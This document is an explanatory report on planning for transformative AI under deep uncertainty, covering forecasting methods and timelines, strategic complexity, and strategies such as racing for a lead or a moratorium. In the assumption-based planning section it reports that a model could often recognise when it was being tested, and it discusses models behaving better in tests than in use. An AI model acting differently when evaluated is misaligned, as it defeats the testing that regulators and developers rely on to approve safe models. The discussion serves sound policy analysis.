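# Planning for Transformative AI under Deep Uncertainty

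## What makes planning for transformative AI so uncertain

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations have begun to plan for it without knowing when it will come, what form it will take or how dangerous it will be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists what people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025, from quantum theory and the structure of DNA to penicillin and the atomic bomb, and considers a century of such change arriving in a decade. At that tenfold pace, the 23 years between the first atomic bomb and the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to a little over two.

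Two related terms describe what AI can do rather than its effect on the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Companies and researchers define AGI in many ways, so two people who give different dates for it may disagree only about the definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine cheap machines that could replace nearly all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth that speeds up, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. They assume this scenario and do not argue that it is likely. An AI's effect on the world can also differ from what its range of abilities would suggest. AI that did only laboratory science might transform the world without being able to do a nurse's job,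 and an AGI that cost too much to run might change little for years.

As of December 2026, the best public models work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and they often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has settled long-standing problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Researchers still have only imperfect methods for making these systems do what their developers intend and for detecting when they do not.

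### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where someone can calculate the chances, from uncertainty, where nobody can. An insurer with records of a million drivers can estimate how many will crash next year, though not which ones. There is no record of earlier transitions to superintelligence, so an estimate such as "a 10% chance of catastrophe" rests on judgement and on some model of how the catastrophe would happen.

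The choice of model can matter more than the numbers that go into it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines an estimate of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) that treats layers of protection like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster requires a hole in every slice. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of the way the layers relate to one another. Simple arithmetic shows how much such relations can matter. If four layers each have an even chance of failing, all four fail one time in sixteen when they fail independently. When a common cause makes them stand or fall together, all four fail one time in two, even though the planner knows just as much about each layer as before.

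Deep uncertainty is a broader condition than Knight's. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, applies the term where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and all three apply to transformative AI. The dispute over values is easy to overlook, but it could lead people who agree on every fact to want opposite policies. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who care a great deal about their own long-term survival may want superintelligence soon enough to benefit from the medicine it could bring. Someone who counts future generations equally might accept decades of delay for a modest cut in the risk of extinction.

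Most planning consists of forecasting future conditions, then choosing whatever does best under the forecast. Rob Lempert and Michelle Miro call this "predict-then-act" in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, a course for the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit. It works well when the uncertainties are small but can fail when they are large, as it did for the Channel Tunnel between England and France. Marchau, Walker and colleagues recount in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019) that most studies of the tunnel left out competition from cheap airlines and how ferry companies would change their prices in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecasters had expected.

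Climate researchers have argued for years about whether planners should do without probabilities. Some hold that nobody can derive reliable odds for future emissions and that publishing odds would mislead. Others reply that if experts refuse to give probabilities, ministers and journalists will supply worse ones. Much the same arguments can be made about AI.

Marchau and colleagues also grade uncertainty into levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, based on how much the planner knows about the outside forces at work, the system those forces act on, the outcomes, and the weight that people will put on each outcome. The post, the supermarket queue and the umbrella below are their examples.

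| Level | What the planner knows | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough that nobody measures the doubt | Whether the post will come tomorrow | Next month's computing bill for a chatbot with steady traffic |
| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities worth trusting | Which supermarket queue to join | How often a filter will miss a familiar kind of harmful request, after a large test |
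| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Keeping an umbrella in the car in case of rain | Whether a legislature will pass, weaken or reject a bill on AI audits |
| 4a | Many plausible futures and competing models | Choosing a profession at eighteen | How much AI that does AI research will speed up further progress |
| 4b | Only that one does not know | Choosing a newspaper career in 1975 with no inkling of the web | A capability that no researcher has yet thought to test for |

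At level 1, planners only need to vary the inputs slightly and check whether the answer changes. At level 2, they use statistics and expected values. At level 3, they write a few scenarios and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. Deep uncertainty begins at level 4. A single decision can involve several levels at once. For example, a government may know the cost of a testing laboratory to within a few per cent but have no agreed model of the dangers the laboratory should test for.

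### Strategic complexity

In the closing chapters of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave reasons to doubt that sensible-looking steps will always help at least a little. Actions, technologies and rivals' reactions interact, so a step that looks helpful may do harm. This difficulty is called strategic complexity.

*Superintelligence 27* (2015), from Katja Grace's online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, summarises his reasoning about faster computer chips, which have both harmful and helpful effects. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It also leaves more spare computing power available when AI reaches human level, which makes for a faster takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. But cheap hardware also made possible the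 internet, through which people worried about AI found one another. Bostrom concluded that faster hardware was probably bad on balance.

Work on one technology can also lead to another. Some researchers hoped to reach machine intelligence through whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, because they expected the copy to have human values. But this work might first produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying any person, and Bostrom thought such AI could be more dangerous than AI built on other principles. Funding emulation because it seems safer may therefore increase the risk.

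The order in which technologies arrive also matters. A well-controlled superintelligence could protect the world against the misuse of molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atom-scale machines), whereas nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. Humanity would therefore face only one of the two dangers if superintelligence came first, instead of both. Bostrom weighed this reason for haste against the time that safety research needs by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays in its present condition. A step risk comes with a particular transition and depends mostly on how well people have prepared. Delay increases state risk but may reduce step risk, and Bostrom judged that waiting a decade would add very little state risk.

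Kenzi Amodei questioned that judgement in a conversation that Grace reported in *Superintelligence 27*. The sky shows no sign of other civilisations, so perhaps some disaster usually stops them before they spread. A runaway superintelligence that colonised space would be visible too, so the empty sky suggests other dangers, possibly ones that strike before AI. A member of the group replied that an AI could destroy its makers and never spread into space. If so, the empty sky is weak evidence about which danger comes first, and the case for haste loses that support.

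Competition between developers adds a further difficulty. In a model that Bostrom describes, several teams race to build superintelligence, each trades safety for speed, and the winner takes everything. The danger rises with the number of teams. On average, it also rises with how much the teams know about each other's progress, since closely matched teams take less care over safety. In this model, promoting openness between laboratories could therefore make matters worse. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, objected in *Superintelligence 28* that the model is probably too simple to fit reality, because customers may reward careful firms, and AI that works closely with people may have to be safe in order to be useful. The finding applies only to the extent that safety measures slow development. It may also fail once rivals have made a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who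 leads a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, argues in the 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, with radical transparency as one of its terms. Openness might help sustain such an agreement, even if it makes a race more dangerous.

Companies also react to regulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) distinguishes complicated systems, such as jet engines, which experts can take apart and predict, from complex systems, whose parts adapt to what is done to them. The AI industry, with its customers and regulators, is complex. A firm whose product falls into a high-risk legal category may split it into modules that each escape the category, or push the risky part onto its customers. Compliance then improves on paper while the harm moves somewhere with less supervision. To predict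 what a rule will do, a planner therefore has to consider how companies will respond to it, though this does not show that rules generally fail.

### Bostrom's advice in 2014

Bostrom proposed looking for work with three properties. It should be time-sensitive, with results the world needs before superintelligence arrives. On this view, the value of a discovery is only the benefit of having it sooner than someone else would have found it, which means much of pure mathematics and philosophy could wait for more capable minds. The work should also be elastic to effort, so that a little more money or talent makes a visible difference. World peace is important and urgent, but a few more people working on it are unlikely to bring it much closer. Finally, the work should be robust, doing good across many scenarios and moral views, because a plan that depends on one reading of the situation may be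 harmful under another. Some readers objected that preferring robust work to whatever has the highest expected value is a mistake in reasoning.

Bostrom thought strategic analysis and capacity building best met his criteria. Strategic analysis meant, above all, searching for crucial considerations, which are arguments that could overturn a conclusion about what to aim for. Capacity building meant recruiting able people and donors who take the long-term future seriously and can shift their efforts as understanding improves. It also requires a willingness to act on bad news. Bostrom asked whether a project that had spent years and millions on a promising design would really start again if somebody found that a different approach would be safer.

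The sharpest disagreement at the time was over whether any of this was time-sensitive. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared work against evil AI to work against overpopulation on Mars, which might become a problem in perhaps hundreds of years but which nobody could usefully work on yet. Grace included Ng's remarks in *Superintelligence 29*, and a reader replied that an overcrowded Mars would be obvious, whereas the point at which safety work becomes feasible might pass unnoticed until it was too late. Progress since then has made a gap of hundreds of years hard to defend. It has also weakened part of Bostrom's case for analysis and recruitment, because their benefits take time to arrive. In 2014 Bostrom could write that superintelligence might be many decades away, but a planner in 2026 has to ask how much of the benefit will come in time.

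### The main unknowns

Six questions account for most of what a planner would like to know and does not.

- Timing: when will a stated level of AI arrive?
- Technical route: which methods will get there? Brundage (2015), in the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, went through the routes that Bostrom considered, which included brain emulation and the biological enhancement of human intelligence. The more pressing question now is how far present AI methods will go without a new idea.
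- Speed of takeoff: will AI pass from human level to far beyond it in weeks or in decades? A slow takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes, but also time for several rival powers to reach superintelligence together.
- Difficulty of alignment: how hard is it to make advanced AI pursue the aims that its developers intend?
- Conduct of rivals: will other companies and states race, cheat or cooperate? Eric Drexler, in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, points to Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that sat undetected in American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Secrecy keeps analysts from knowing even what their own side knows, and new AI may change what either side can find out.
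- Speed of adoption: once the technology exists, how quickly will firms, armies and public services put it to use?

These questions are hard to answer separately. Kokotajlo thinks that researchers could probably solve alignment given enough time, but that on the present course they will not have it. Suppose, hypothetically, that alignment takes either three or twelve years of work, that superintelligence arrives in either five or fifteen years, and that governments can agree to delay its arrival by eight years. The delay determines whether researchers finish in time only if alignment takes twelve years and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five. In the other three cases, they finish in time anyway. Governments that knew exactly how long alignment would take, or exactly when superintelligence would arrive, but not both, might therefore be unable to tell whether the delay was worthwhile.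 The two may also be linked, since AI that brings superintelligence closer might do some of the alignment research.

Planners have to commit money, staff or law before the uncertainty is resolved. A planner may be an official deciding how many people to hire to test new models, a laboratory manager deciding what would justify holding back a release, or a foundation officer choosing between five-year fellowships and emergency grants. Their powers and goals differ, but their work is similar. They read the forecasts, identify the assumptions on which each proposed strategy depends, and test the strategies against many futures, including ones in which rivals act to counter them. They then choose a strategy, divide effort between preparing for early and late arrival of transformative AI, and make a plan that can change when the evidence does.

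## What forecasts can tell a planner

Forecasters in 2026 put the arrival of AI that matches or outperforms people anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Much of that range would remain even if they agreed on every fact, because they use different methods and define arrival differently.

### How forecasters reach their dates

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to ask people who work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked, traces how their answers have changed. In 2022, the median AI researcher in a large survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date was 2047. Repeated surveys track these changes well. But knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it, and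 people who choose to work on AI may be unusually hopeful about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures, from a panel that answered in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, gave 2047. Shortening the experts' forecast to "experts expect AGI in 2050" drops the condition. For a single person who held all the experts' median views, the chance by 2050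 would be half of 80%, or 40%, and it would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

Prediction platforms react faster than surveys. On Metaculus, where forecasters earn scores for accuracy, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's users have a good record on short-term questions. A question about AGI, though, needs a definition that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a narrower definition is easier to meet, which makes the forecast date earlier. Real-money markets also struggle with distant events because few people want to tie up their money for decades.

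Other forecasters build models based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation the human brain performs and uses that to estimate how much computing it would take to train a comparable AI. It then projects when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would put that amount within reach. The median date was around 2050, but analysts who put recent trends into such models get dates around 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, built a similar model that uses measured trends in AI performance instead of the brain. Its default inputs gave a median date of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

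Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and the effect on forecasts of transformative AI depends on how fast the computing used in training grows. If it keeps growing fivefold a year, roughly its rate since 2010, a thousandfold error in the estimated computing requirement moves the forecast date by about four years. If growth slows to 50% a year, the same error moves the date by about 17 years.

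The last method extends a measured trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

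Going from 27 hours to 2,000, about a working year, takes a little over six doublings. That happens in autumn 2028 at the recent pace, or mid-2030 at the older one. The choice of trend matters more than errors in the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for doubt about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date by only four or five months.

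Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so a curve may bend upwards or flatten because of its scale.

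AI agents also do worse on ordinary work than on test tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that extrapolated horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. They probably do for messy work, but OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so performance on real work is also improving fast.

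Nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, once used time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because a new model was impressive. By August the group called the method's weaknesses huge. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

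### Why no single year sums up a forecast

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's published forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was later, in 2030, because the probability for each year rose steeply and then declined slowly over decades. The 80% range, which excludes the earliest 10% and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

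Summarizing Kokotajlo's forecast as "2028" would give a date by which he thought the event was unlikely to have happened. "2030" is better, but most listeners would take it to mean 2029 to 2031. Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential term.

| Presidential term | Chance that the AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
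| Later, or never | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in 65% of cases, including those with the least time to prepare and those with enough time for slow projects to produce results.

Kokotajlo's view has since changed. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that progress there was about twice the historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the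 world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

Outsiders cannot check the main evidence for this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

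Ord's median forecast for transformative AI that could also take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who has long expected a slower transition, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil's earlier median, for the automation of all remote work, was 2045.

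| Forecaster | What arrives | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | About even odds before 2028 | 35% to 65%, depending on the author |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by a fairly low standard | 2033 | Very broad |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% for an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any expert before 2029 |
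| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI as the panel defines it | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance that it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

Erdil's row shows how far the camps overlap. A planner who noted only the 2040 date would miss Erdil's one-in-five chance of something drastic within about two years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even choosing the right expert to believe would leave that expert's uncertainty in place.

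### What forecasters disagree about

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining differences to three questions, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff.

The capability question is whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether a new idea is needed. Optimists point out that performance has improved predictably with computing power over several orders of magnitude. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that language models cannot reach AGI because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Some doubters add that these models may also be unable to invent their replacement.

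AI's recent results in mathematics count against the broader doubts about its reasoning. But a computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model by letting it try repeatedly until it succeeds. They have no such check for choosing a research direction. METR's November tests included some work that is similarly hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The dispute over AI capability is now largely about how far skill at checkable work carries over to work that is harder to check.

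Diffusion concerns how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. People who expect fast diffusion add that a capable enough AI could help firms install and use it, while sceptics reply that signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital. If diffusion is slow, an engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Users' own reports are weak evidence either way. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much they gain.

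Forecasters disagree about how takeoff would unfold. Some expect AI to speed up research slightly before speeding it up dramatically, which would give the world years of warning. Others think automated research could squeeze years of progress into months inside a company before outsiders noticed. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to keep superintelligence a decade or more away even after AI can do all the research.

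Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the METR assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. For that to happen, better AI must supply more research labour, the extra labour must produce more progress, and the progress must be large enough to start a still faster round. The evidence is strongest for the first of these steps. The doubled pace also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would make extra labour useless, but Davidson thinks the shortage could still limit progress later.

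### The record so far

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, because on most definitions it has not arrived. Older predictions have a poor record. In a collection of 95 that Sarma and colleagues cite, the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they wrote.

Several prominent forecasts of smaller milestones have proved too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. That year the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, or about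 6% a year at a constant annual rate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language used to check the proof by computer, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A planner still cannot correct every forecast by subtracting a few years, because AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding.

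The wording of a question can change a forecast more than new evidence does. The survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task also asked about the full automation of labour, and the median answer was 2116. The two questions sound alike, but full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report on its panel after a critic found an error in how it had handled a question about the panel's own future verdict, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2050 figure also comes from a question of that type. Experts who expect their colleagues to be slow to call anything AGI should give a later date than they would for the technology itself.

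Benchmarks also become less informative over time. GPT-3 answered about 43% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge from 2020. By 2023, GPT-4 reached 86%, close to the human expert level of about 90%. Later models scored so close together near the top that the test could no longer distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability.

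Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of chip improvement became a target that the whole semiconductor industry planned around, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast with a plea to pause or slow frontier development. If governments and companies did so, the forecast would look wrong in 2028 partly because people had believed it.

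Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each signal is, rather than how accurately it would predict a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | Capability needs it but may not follow from it |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be collectively wrong |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants are not a representative sample |
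| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific predicted years | Low | No track record, and small changes to inputs move them a lot |
| Forecasts of growth and jobs | Low | No consensus across disciplines on the speed of adoption |

Two of the high ratings seem generous. The firms that invest most in AI also announce some of the earliest dates, so their spending is hardly independent evidence for their forecasts. Forecasters also read one another's work, and many of those who moved their dates forward in November 2026 did so after reading the same METR assessment. Revisions prompted by the same document give a planner only one piece of evidence, however many forecasters make them.

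### Should probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive do not measure how dangerous it will be, and estimates of that danger are based on even less evidence. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count, as insurers do, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. They have to rely on personal judgement, which can look like measurement when it is expressed as a number.

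A forecaster's good record on other questions does not establish that their forecasts about AI are reliable. Suppose that one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each one chance in 10,000. Even if the first is right, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 happens, and the second will then look like the better forecaster. Discussion may not resolve disagreements between forecasters either. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

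Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people, for example by forbidding developers to release AI models openly, owes them reasons they can examine rather than somebody's hunch. They still think governments should address the risk, and they favour measures that would be worth having even if it turned out to be negligible.

Forecasters who defend these numbers reply that people who refuse to give one still rely on an unstated guess. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, rejecting the measure makes sense only if the chance of the disaster is below one in 5,000. An official who rejects it without naming a probability has acted as though the chance were that low, and others can't challenge that figure because it was never stated. The official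 may have had another reason, such as doubt that the measure would work, but writing down the numbers would reveal that too.

This reply shows that a probability is hard to avoid, but not that anyone can estimate it well. Often a rough range is enough. If a measure is justified whether the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 or one in ten, officials can adopt it without settling which estimate is right. The dispute matters most for measures that have serious drawbacks and are justified only towards the top of the range, such as a long halt to AI development. To decide on those, a planner needs a method that works with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

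### Using forecasts in a plan

Forecasts are most useful when a planner treats them as estimates of a deadline. Suppose a government needs until January 2029 to staff a laboratory for testing AI. The distribution that Ord analysed gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive first, and Kokotajlo would now put the chance much higher. By the expert panel's medians, the chance doesn't reach even 20% until 2039. If the laboratory is worth building under all of these forecasts, the planner need not wait for forecasters to agree. If the choice between two designs depends on having five years to finish, the planner knows to look into why forecasters disagree about whether such AI will arrive within five years.

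The forecast also has to be about the right event. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, even if it never leaves the company that built it, so security planners need forecasts of capability. Officials who plan for unemployment can watch wages and redundancies, but Sarma and colleagues warn that unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to set up and must exist before people lose their jobs.

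Forecasts seldom show what an action would achieve. A minister given a forecast of a 20% chance of catastrophe still does not know whether a new licensing law would reduce that chance to 10%, leave it unchanged or raise it. Planners can ask forecasters for conditional estimates instead, such as the chance of a serious accident by 2030 with the law and without it. These estimates would still be judgements, but they would be about the decision the minister has to make.

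Wide uncertainty does not justify picking a convenient date. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it will not, because experts consider that outcome credible too. Waiting for experts to agree is no better, since they may not agree until the AI has arrived. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds of superhuman AI researchers in 2027. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that date allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

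## The strategies on offer and the assumptions each depends on

Governments can choose among at least half a dozen detailed strategies for transformative AI. Each looks good in the future its supporters expect, so asking what would have to be true for each to work is more useful than comparing what supporters hope for. In the late 1980s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a procedure for this, called assumption-based planning, to help the US Army plan for the long term.

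### Assumption-based planning

The procedure starts from an existing plan. Suppose a government intends to let companies release new AI models only after a public laboratory has tested them. The planner first lists the plan's assumptions. Dewar suggested searching the text for "will" and "must", which often mark claims that nobody has defended. The laboratory plan depends on companies handing over their models, on the government finding enough testers, on a steady supply of electricity, and on models behaving in tests as they will in use.

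The planner then identifies the load-bearing assumptions, which are those that would make the plan fail if they were false. The plan still works if testers' salaries rise, though it costs more, but it fails if models behave better in tests than in use, because the laboratory will then approve dangerous models.

For each assumption a plan depends on, the planner asks what could make it fail during the plan's life. A long power cut, for example, would close the laboratory but is unlikely. The assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in use is already in doubt. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test.

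Dewar distinguished shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Here, a shaping action could be for the government to fund research into tests that models cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Hedging actions could include monitoring models after release and giving officials the power to withdraw them. The planner also chooses signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is weakening, such as a rise in the share of tests that models recognise as tests.

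The method cannot reveal an assumption that nobody thinks to question. Counting assumptions is also a poor way to compare plans. If a plan has five independent load-bearing assumptions, each 80% likely to hold, all five hold only about a third of the time, but a vague plan may depend on just as many that nobody has listed. How each assumption could fail, and whether anyone could do something about it, matters more than how many there are.

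### Racing for a lead

The most direct strategy is for the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued for it in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, which an authoritarian state could use to conquer others and control its own people completely. A government following this strategy would build computing power as fast as it can, keep advanced chips and research secrets from its rivals, and turn its lead into military and economic strength. In the best case, a democracy gets there first and uses part of its lead to make its AI safe.

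The lead therefore has to last long enough to be useful. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power*, an article in Foreign Affairs (2026), argues that most AI-driven discoveries will come from private firms and universities and will spread quickly to America's rivals, leaving Washington only a short time to turn each one into a lasting advantage. It recommends building institutions that can do this before rivals do. At the pace METR measured in November, a six-month lead means the leader's AI can handle tasks about three times as long as its rivals' AI can, but nobody has shown that a gap of that size would decide a war.

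Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what counts as leading, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Winning wars also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. The stronger the case that superintelligence would be decisive, the more the strategy of leading depends on solving alignment quickly.

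A strategy of racing for the lead also assumes that rivals will let the leader win. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently hold the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet collapse. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this a mirage. Jim Mitre argues in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project makes sense for someone who cares only about the lead, but that it might push China into racing too.

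### A moratorium

A moratorium would halt worldwide development of AI above a stated capability level, at least until researchers knew how to make more advanced systems safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls the ability to hold development back when safety requires it "capability restraint". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he treats it as one of three things safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk.

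Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, the public could still use today's chatbots. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes barring AGI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI. At best, the world would gain decades for alignment research while giving up little that it now enjoys.

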